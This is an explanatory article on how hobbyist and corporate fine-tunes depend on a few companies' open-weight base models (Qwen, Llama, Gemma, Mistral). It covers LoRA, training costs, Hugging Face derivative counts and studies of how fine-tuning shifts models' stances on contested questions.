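# Community fine-tunes and the corporate base models they depend on

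## What a base model is and why fine-tuners start from one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Some developers publish these weights, and other people download them and train them further for their own purposes. The model they start from is called a base model, and the result is a derivative. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosts more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Most of the adapted language models there start from bases that a few companies trained, above all Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Mistral.

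A typical derivative takes an afternoon to make. A small team called Aiconic trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write like one particular person, using 6,128 pairs of Telegram messages from that person's chat history, with their consent. According to the team's post on Qwen's page for the model, the work took three and a half hours on one rented gaming graphics card (GPU) and cost about $1.50. In blind comparisons on 30 prompts held back from training, the adapted model beat the original every time, though the person's real replies won 71% of the three-way comparisons. The team then put the adapted model on Hugging Face. By default, Qwen3-8B writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the adapted model kept doing this, with a short, chatty reply at the end, until the team switched the reasoning off.

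### What happens to a model before and after its release

Alibaba had trained Qwen3-8B in two phases before Aiconic started. In pretraining, a developer runs a model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a pretrained base, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers all later training that shapes how the model answers, and it produces an instruct model.

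Most of this training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Preference optimization shows it better and worse answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more probable; common variants are PPO, DPO and GRPO. Fine-tuners use the same methods on a smaller scale. In *qwen3-8b-human-sft*, GMatherne trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,800 human-written answers from StackExchange and Reddit to make its explanations pass for human writing, then applied DPO. According to the model card, accuracy on 16 test questions, judged by GPT-5, fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 3.25 after SFT and 2.88 after DPO. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the number of answers with at least one error rose from 3 to 15, which is hard to attribute to chance.

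In everyday use, "base model" covers both pretrained bases and instruct models, since people fine-tune both. The difference matters for values because an instruct model already carries its developer's choices about what to refuse and how to handle disputed questions. Meta released Llama 3 8B in both forms, and its model card says the fine-tuning data included more than 10 million human-annotated examples. Fine-tuners can't always choose between the two forms. Alibaba published no pretrained base for Qwen3 32B, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes, so anyone who builds on that model builds on Alibaba's assistant. A pretrained base can also be trained on more than ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues, who trained the Olmo 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI, mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into a late stretch of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model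 for post-training.

Fine-tuners learn partly by trial and error whether a base model or an instruct version is the better starting point. Sao10K, the hobbyist who made the role-playing and fiction model *Llama-3.1-8B-Stheno-v3.4*, complained that Meta's instruct version felt "overbaked" and that tuning the pretrained base had gone badly too.

Most small projects leave the original weights alone and train an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces each weight matrix W that it touches with

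W′ = W + γBA

where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change in training. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, with about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 needs 4,096 × 16 entries for B and as many for A, some 131,000 in all. (Aiconic used a variant called DoRA, also at rank 16.) Training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model does, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every weight, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models in which adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium post-training datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. The limit is relevant to continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes next-word training on a large body of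 new text, often in another language.

Other derivatives need little training or none. A merge combines the weights of several existing models into a new one. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another.

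A single hobby project can combine several of these steps. For a hackathon, ai-sherpa (2026) made *Qwen3-8B-Kintsugi*, a model that comments on people's dreams in the vocabulary of Jungian psychology. Training took 45 seconds on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip, and the whole job cost about $3. The developer then folded the adapter into the weights (which fine-tuners also call merging, though it involves only one model) and quantized the result so that it runs without a GPU. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, drafted all 50 training examples. In the model card, ai-sherpa concedes that the model therefore learned Claude's baseline voice rather than a human writer's, and expects it to behave like plain Qwen3-8B in any language but English. The model thus descends from two corporate models, Qwen3-8B through its weights and Claude through its training data, but Hugging Face's family trees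 follow weights and are likely to show only Qwen3-8B.

### Why almost nobody starts from nothing

A rule of thumb that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the arithmetic of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is the sum of two operations per parameter and token when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

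6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A generous hobby fine-tune might use 25,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The second figure is 300,000 times smaller. The model is the same size in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the amount of text. An adapter widens the gap a little, because the program can skip the corrections for the frozen weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the Thinking Machines experiments, puts the compute for training an adapter at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

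Meta reports using 1.3 million H100-hours to pretrain Llama 3 8B. According to notes reproduced with QuantFactory's quantized copy, *L3-8B-Stheno-v3.2-GGUF*, the hobbyist behind Stheno used about 24 H100-hours over several runs for an earlier version built on that model. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, Meta's run would cost $2.6 million and the hobbyist's runs $48.

These sums leave out much of what a new model costs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million. Their figure includes crashes and restarts but not the preceding research, which can be expensive. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team spent more than 160,000 GPU-hours on experiments and debugging for a 3-billion-parameter model, over half the cost of the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary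 of the team's own account. That account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes restarting the run after a trillion tokens. For BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an open research collaboration, the final run used only about 37% of the project's energy, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

Staff seem to be a smaller obstacle, since the playbook estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could pretrain something like Llama 3 today. It ranks selecting and cleaning data far above most other influences on quality. Ettinger and colleagues had to assemble 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text before they could choose their mix. A fine-tuner's data can be almost free by comparison. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, labelling 2,000 reports with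 a larger model cost $4.88 and the fine-tuning run cost $1.17.

People without a company behind them sometimes pretrain models. The contributors to *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* took turns on one GPU at a time and finished in about 90 H100-hours. They trained on 5.2 billion tokens, and Llama 3 had nearly 3,000 times as many. Volunteers can therefore train a model from scratch, but a few hundred dollars probably won't produce one that competes with a free download. Companies have also made small models unusually good value for anyone who downloads them. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models far longer than is efficient for the training budget because the extra training gives better answers for the same running cost, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. The playbook advises most would-be developers to spend a few days building on Qwen3 or Gemma 3 first.

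The practice is only a few years old. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) traces it to Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, followed by Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, in September. Hobbyists were soon making companion and role-play models. An early one, *Meet Samantha*, was trained on 6,000 conversations in an hour on four GPUs. Much small-scale work has since moved to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (September 2024) and Qwen3 (April 2025).

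### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published anything else. Open-source AI has a stricter definition, issued by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

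A permissive licence does not meet this test by itself. Qwen3-8B comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows nearly any use, but it is still an open-weight model because its developer has released neither the training data nor a full account of them. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit research groups, passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) later examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe the definition requires.

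Missing information about training data matters when a fine-tuner wants to know where a base model's viewpoints come from. Meta's card describes Llama 3's pretraining text as "a new mix of publicly available online data" and gives its size and cut-off dates. A fine-tuner cannot learn from this which newspapers, religious texts or forums the mix contained, how much weight each language had, or what the filters removed. If the model's answers consistently take the same position on some dispute, the fine-tuner cannot tell whether the cause is the text, the filters or the later training. The missing data arguably matter little for the fine-tuning itself. The Open Source Initiative holds that training data are not the equivalent of source code, since people who modify a trained model mostly work on the weights, and it lets developers describe data that they cannot legally share. Aiconic, for example,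 needed nothing from Alibaba's corpus.

Not knowing what a base model was trained on has also made mathematics results hard to interpret. Researchers tested reinforcement learning on open-weight models and found gains even when the rewards were spurious. Ettinger and colleagues list as one likely reason that the models' undisclosed training data contained the test questions. Thinking Machines ran some of its experiments on Llama because Qwen's pretraining data were known to improve mathematics performance, which made it hard to tell what the new training had added.

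Fine-tuners also cannot change the original training data. They can train the model further on new text, but nobody outside the company can remove a source or loosen a filter and run the original training again. Olmo 3's developers removed that obstacle by publishing its data, though repeating all of its training would cost millions of dollars. They also released intermediate checkpoints, the weights as they stood at earlier points in training, so an outsider could redo just the late 100-billion-token stretch. That stretch took about a day and a half on 1,024 chips, or roughly $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which a university or a public broadcaster could afford but a hobbyist could not.

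### Four senses of pluralism

How much pluralism derivative models can provide depends on whether one counts publishers (the people and organisations that release models), the models themselves, their value profiles, or the viewpoints in the answers users actually get. A value profile is the pattern of stances a model takes across contested questions, as measured by a stated test.

The number of models can be much larger than the number of distinct value profiles. Hugging Face lists 34 direct descendants of Sao10K's Stheno v3.4, and 18 of them are quantizations, compressed versions meant to behave as much like the original as possible. If the compression works as intended, those 18 add no new value profile. Aiconic, GMatherne and ai-sherpa are independent publishers with distinct products, but all three started from Qwen3-8B, which they trained on chat messages, forum explanations and dream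 commentary. They measured style, format and accuracy, but none reports testing its model's stance on a moral or political question. Whether their models differ from Qwen3-8B, or from one another, on such questions is therefore unknown.

A small number of base models does not necessarily mean uniform viewpoints, though. One company could release several models with different profiles, and a single model can generate arguments for different positions on request.

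Use is more concentrated than supply. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. By comparison, ai-sherpa's page showed 28 downloads in a month and GMatherne's showed 148. Downloads measure use only roughly, since one copy can serve every user of an app. Still, a model with an unusual outlook and 28 downloads adds to the first three counts but adds almost nothing to the fourth. Full viewpoint pluralism requires both models that differ in their positions, priorities and cultural assumptions and people who use them.

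## How many derivatives descend from how few companies

### How Hugging Face records a model's parent

Hugging Face builds its model family trees from what uploaders declare. The base_model field in a model's metadata names its parent, and the site turns this into a tag that also marks the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. If the uploader leaves the field blank, the model has no recorded parent, even if its weights came from another model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. A third of the models had no model card, where uploaders normally fill in the field.

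Counting by tag also misses models that are not on Hugging Face. Developers publish some on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and companies keep others private. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A company can sell access to such a model without publishing the weights.

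Counts also depend on how many generations they include. Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models, in a tree spanning five generations, but only 18 were direct children.

### Qwen's share of new derivatives

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) focus on language models. They keep a list of about 1,500 models from the main developers and track by month which new uploads name one of these as their parent. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer, in formats such as GGUF and MLX. Because the named parent has to be on the list, a fine-tune of a hobbyist's fine-tune is probably left out too.

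By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, Europe's share, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, mostly under a permissive licence, and both probably helped.

Economists often convert shares like these into an effective number of suppliers:

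N = 1 / Σs²

Here s is each supplier's share, and the sum runs over all of them. Five suppliers with 20% each give exactly 5, and the result approaches 1 as one of them takes over. For February 2026, Qwen and Meta contribute 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.488 to the sum. The other 20% adds 0.04 if a single company has all of it and next to nothing if many companies share it. The effective number therefore lies between

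1 / 0.528 = 1.89 and 1 / 0.488 = 2.05

In other words, the supply of bases was about as concentrated as if two companies had split it equally.

That month may have been unusual, though. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand warn that the launch may have exaggerated Qwen's lead in downloads. The same could easily be true of derivatives. An earlier month shows how far a single figure can go wrong: they attribute an outlier in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter. (June 2024 is also when they first have Qwen as the leading base, so its real lead may have started later. Meta had its best half-year for derivatives just afterwards.)

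Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern over the whole period from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen at 40% or more, Meta and Google at about 10% each, and everyone else well below that. If Qwen had 40% and no other supplier exceeded 10%, the effective number of suppliers was between 4.5 and 5.6. If Qwen had 50%, it was between 3.3 and 3.7. The period is probably better described as having three to five suppliers than two.

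Fine-tuners also depended on very few companies before Qwen's rise. If Mistral accounted for all of Europe's 58% in January 2024, the effective number of companies was then between 2 and 3. The lead has since passed from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba, so fine-tuners seem willing to switch when a better base model appears.

Base models from outside the big companies account for a small share of derivatives. Separate figures are hard to find for the Allen Institute's Olmo or for Apertus, which Swiss public universities developed, but the regional shares give an upper limit for Olmo. Lambert and Brand assign each developer to China, Europe or the United States. In February 2026, Chinese developers had 70% and European developers 4%, which leaves 26% for American developers. Meta had 11%, so about 15% remained for Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, IBM, the Allen Institute and a few others.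 If Google had its usual 10%, the others together had about 5%, and Olmo's part of that was presumably small. Apertus may not be counted at all, since Mistral and Hugging Face are the only European developers in the scheme.

### Why the totals differ

Shares of new derivatives show what fine-tuners have chosen recently. Hugging Face and Alibaba also publish running totals, which differ widely. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, published the same month, listed 151,448, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes.

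The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's Spring report, gives more than 113,000 derivatives for March, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives over 100,000 for the same month. If the ratio between Intelligibberish's two counts stayed the same, the broader one would have reached about 268,000 by August. Models on ModelScope and elsewhere could make up the rest. Alibaba has not explained its figure in enough detail to confirm this.

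The newest total comes from Hugging Face's own Fall report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), published on 30 November. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the report lists more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

| Date | Qwen derivatives | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Hugging Face, narrow count |
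| March 2026 | over 200,000 | Hugging Face, all models with a Qwen tag |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba's statement |
| November 2026 | over 170,000 | Hugging Face |

Alibaba's download figures are higher than Hugging Face's too. The company claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares this with the 2.045 billion that Hugging Face counted for 2026. Even the lower number is far above Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million.

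The Summer report counts 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. It also says Alibaba's Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Nearly half of Meta's derivatives therefore come from models other than Llama. Alibaba has about 52% of the three companies' accumulated derivatives, a much smaller lead than in the monthly figures for early 2026. The accumulated totals still include derivatives of older models that most fine-tuners have stopped using.

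Unsloth is third in that ranking, behind Qwen and Google. It is a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-train form. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may well name Unsloth as the parent. If so, the narrow count understates how much of the ecosystem descends from Alibaba's models.

The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the Summer report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Over the same months, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, for a total of 38,000 to 45,000, or 7% to 8% of the new models.

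Qwen's share is 69% on one count and 8% on another because the counts use different denominators. The 69% comes from Lambert and Brand, who count only language-model derivatives with a parent on their list and at least a few downloads. The 8% is a share of the 530,000 new models, which also include image and speech models, models with no declared parent, and uploads that nobody uses. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. The narrower denominator is better for studying the viewpoints of chatbots, but it doesn't show that two thirds of everything on Hugging Face descends from Qwen.

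The number of uploads is also becoming a poorer guide to the number of people behind them. In September 2026, software that identifies itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site, according to 凤凰网. (A repository is the folder in which Hugging Face stores a model, a dataset or an app.)

### Fine-tunes, adapters and quantizations

The running totals count quantizations along with fine-tunes and adapters, which matter far more for pluralism. Of the 18 direct children of IBM's Granite model, 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, an even larger share than among the descendants of Sao10K's Stheno. Two families are too few to establish a proportion for the whole site, but they suggest that a large part of any raw total could be compressed copies. So Lambert and Brand had good reason to filter many of them out.

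The tags also do not reliably separate adapters from full fine-tunes, because they describe the uploaded files and not the training. A hobbyist who trains an adapter and merges it into the base model's weights before uploading, as ai-sherpa did with the dream-commentary model, will probably tag the result as a fine-tune. If the hobbyist then compresses the model, the "quantization" tag would also be accurate. The number of models tagged as adapters is therefore probably well below the number trained with adapter methods.

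For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had annotators check details that the site's metadata often lacks, including which models derive from which. They found that the use of quantization had grown fivefold in the models people download, and that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, had grown by a factor of 1.4. They describe a new layer of intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who run them.

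These intermediaries can make supply look more varied than it is. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the publisher with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for the desktop program LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. A ranking by publisher would therefore put a volunteer account first, although other organizations trained the models it distributes. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead credit a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, which is more useful for studying dependence.

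### Large American models on Chinese bases

Well-funded companies also start from other companies' weights. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. The few original American models of that size included Inkling from Thinking Machines (952 billion parameters), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series (up to 561 billion), and Trinity-Large from the start-up Arcee AI.

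"Adaptations" here covers quantization, format conversion and tuning for particular chips as well as fine-tuning, so this is less dramatic than it may sound. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than anyone else, and much of that work showcases their own hardware. Converting a model's file format should not change its stance on Taiwan or abortion. The American fine-tunes are the interesting cases for pluralism, but we can't tell from the word "most" how many there are.

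American and European developers were releasing more models again by the autumn. 凤凰网 lists new ones from Thinking Machines, Mistral, Nvidia, Reflection and Meta, whose Muse-Glimmer-30B has an Apache licence and 1.25 million downloads. Derivative counts may take several months to show whether fine-tuners have adopted the new models.

### Whether relatives resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also used the family trees to measure how similar related models are. They treated a model's metadata, such as its licence, languages, task and tags, as a rough counterpart of DNA. They turned the metadata into a vector of terms, giving rare terms more weight, and compared models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The analysis covered only fine-tunes, not merges, adapters or quantizations.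 They reached the same conclusions when they repeated it on the text of model cards and with two other measures of similarity.

Models from the same family were more alike than models paired at random, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than a fine-tune and its parent. Under ordinary inheritance with random mutations, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would drift from the parent in its own direction. The researchers conclude that the traits change quickly and that fine-tuners tend to change them in the same direction.

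One of these shared directions is towards English, as descendants of models that list many languages tend to list only English. Another is towards shorter model cards with more automatically generated text, which could explain much of the resemblance between siblings. Two hobbyists who use the same training software will get nearly identical cards, and neither will look much like the long card that Alibaba wrote for the base model.

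The study compares descriptions of models, not their answers. A Qwen model fine-tuned on English conversations and labeled "English" in its metadata may still be able to answer in Chinese or Arabic. The method would also rate two siblings with the same metadata as identical even if they took opposite sides on a political question. The drift is still some evidence of whom fine-tuners are building for. Of the models that list any language, more than 75% list English, and 4.4% list Chinese, the second most common.

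### Which models people download

Concentration among suppliers matters more because downloads are not spread evenly across derivatives. According to Hugging Face's Summer report, as recounted by 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The site hosts 2.96 million models, so 1.5% is still about 44,000.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted one download per user per day. They found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which made up 97.6% of all downloads. The Summer report's percentages imply only about 426,000 such models a year later, so the two sources must define a download or a model differently.

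The work of Longpre and colleagues also corrects a widely repeated figure. Hugging Face's Spring report (2026) attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models, and the Open Source Initiative uses nearly the same figure. Longpre and colleagues report the same 49.6%, but for 2,875 models, which they got by pooling the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. Someone seems to have mistaken the weekly 200 for the total. Downloads are still very concentrated, but in about 0.15% of the models then on the site rather than 0.01%.

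Some of those downloads are automated. For example, a test for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small, old model from Meta that hardly anyone uses for anything else. To reduce this noise, Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads in the first year after a model's creation.

Longpre and colleagues find that Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion drew in large numbers of hobbyists. The share held by developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half, even when downloads of derivatives are credited to their base models. The researchers think DeepSeek and Qwen may be the start of a new consolidation. Their data cover image, speech and classification models as well as chatbots, so downloads could be widely spread overall even if a handful of companies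 supply nearly all the language-model bases.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting services without downloading them. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosted models, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the open-model text in January 2026 and those of the phone maker Xiaomi processed 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen, the most popular choice for fine-tuning, was not among the leaders there. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers too unusual to represent users in general. Lambert and Brand have more confidence in the data because its broad trends match those in downloads.

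## How far fine-tuning moves a model's values

Hugging Face's family trees show which models share a parent, but not whether those models give different answers about abortion or immigration. Researchers can test for changes by asking a model the same contested questions before and after fine-tuning. They have mostly done this with models they trained themselves, so the results show what fine-tuning can do to a base model such as Llama or Qwen3, but are weaker evidence of what hobbyists have actually done with one.

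### What counts as a change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe a model's value on a topic with three probabilities: that an answer supports the topic, that it opposes it, and that it stays neutral. They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimates the three probabilities for every answer, and the researchers average them over the topic. Drift is the change in one of the averages between two checkpoints:

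M(s) = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

Here s can be support, neutral or oppose. If a model went from 20% to 50% neutral answers on immigration, its neutral drift would be +0.30.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train pretrained base models of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), each on one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca about 47,000 instructions with answers, which an older OpenAI model had generated. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

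Training on either WildChat or Alpaca changed the models' stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. With WildChat, the neutral share was already within the margin of error of its eventual peak after 9% of the training steps.

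The models seem to have picked up the stance of their training data. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced answer, so a model can score as more neutral without getting any better at explaining both sides.

### Why preference data often changes less

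Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model on the preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. SimPO simplifies DPO by dropping its comparison with the starting model.

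The paper's conclusion that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift" is a little too strong for its own numbers. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. These shifts are larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration, though smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat.

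The preference data probably explain why many of the other changes were small. In most pairs, the better and the worse answer take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. DPO's loss for one pair shows why this matters:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and the worse answer, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities in the starting model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed setting. Training lowers the loss by widening the difference between the two logarithms. If both answers favour immigration, this makes one way of writing more likely than another but does little to change the model's stance.

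To test the explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They ran the training twice, first with the supporting answers marked as better and then with the opposing ones. Under DPO, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for abortion rose by 0.84 in the first run, and its opposition rose by 0.90 in the second. On immigration, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. Preference training can therefore move the same model toward either side of an issue if the answers in each pair take opposing positions on it.

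PPO hardly moved this model's stance on immigration, and SimPO raised support by only 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the contrast to the mathematics of the three methods, and PPO did move values further when they weakened its penalty. But they also ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so this could easily account for part of the difference. PPO also had a larger effect in another of their set-ups, where it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54.

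### Learning from a mixture of opinions

Real training data rarely take only one side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what models learn from data that mix two sides. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which the majorities of two groups give different answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each for training, which gave 2,500 examples for the party questions, and kept the other half for testing. They then varied the share of training examples that carried one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

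Three pretrained bases went through the training: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B. There were five training paths, all beginning with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. (GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.)

The agreement score counts how many of the model's answers match each group's majority answer, n₁ and n₂:

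Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the slant in its training data:

Amplification = Agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

Amplification = p − Agreement, if p is below 0.5

After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, meaning it sided with the Democratic majority on about 72 of the 100 party questions covered in training and with the Republican majority on about 28. Amplification was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

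Some of this amplification comes from how agreement is scored. The score uses only the model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly on every question would still be counted as giving the Democratic answer every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. It also persisted when they added five times as many general-knowledge examples as opinion examples. Models they trained to reason before answering came much closer to reproducing the original mixture.

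The training path affected amplification more than the base did. Averaging the results over the three bases and three pairs of groups gives 0.04 for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, and 0.17 for SFT followed by DPO only. Averaging by base gives a much narrower range, from 0.10 for Qwen to 0.13 for Llama. This comparison measures how strongly similar-sized models take up new opinions. It doesn't show which values they already have from pretraining.

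It is also doubtful how much of the effect reflects opinion. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the trend usually reversed too, so that models with more Democratic training data agreed less with Democrats. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers. Agreement also shifted on questions left out of training, though by less. Option numbers may explain some of that shift, because many of the questions run along a scale and a habit of picking high or low numbers could carry over to new ones. The experiment is better evidence of what models absorb from a slanted dataset than of the opinions they would express in conversation.

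### Starting from a company's instruct model

Many fine-tuners want to change or remove a stance that a model already has. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different party preferences, with Democratic agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every copy to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on balanced data changed the copies' preferences little. It moved an extreme copy back to the middle only when a clear majority of the data favored the opposing party.

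Preferences were even harder to remove after both SFT and DPO had instilled them. A final round of GRPO failed to restore balance, whatever the mixture, in four of the eleven Llama copies, five Qwen copies and eight OLMo copies. The learning rate also complicates these comparisons. It was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO, so DPO might have erased more at a higher rate.

Liu and colleagues also repeated their main experiment on instruct versions of the three models. After SFT, the party agreement scores differed by an average of only 0.02 from those of models that started as pretrained bases. DPO and GRPO results depended more on the starting point. A fine-tuner who wants a different stance should therefore probably begin with SFT on examples that address the issue directly, and test the result. Preference pairs that reward only clearer or livelier writing are likely to leave most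 of the company's choices in place.

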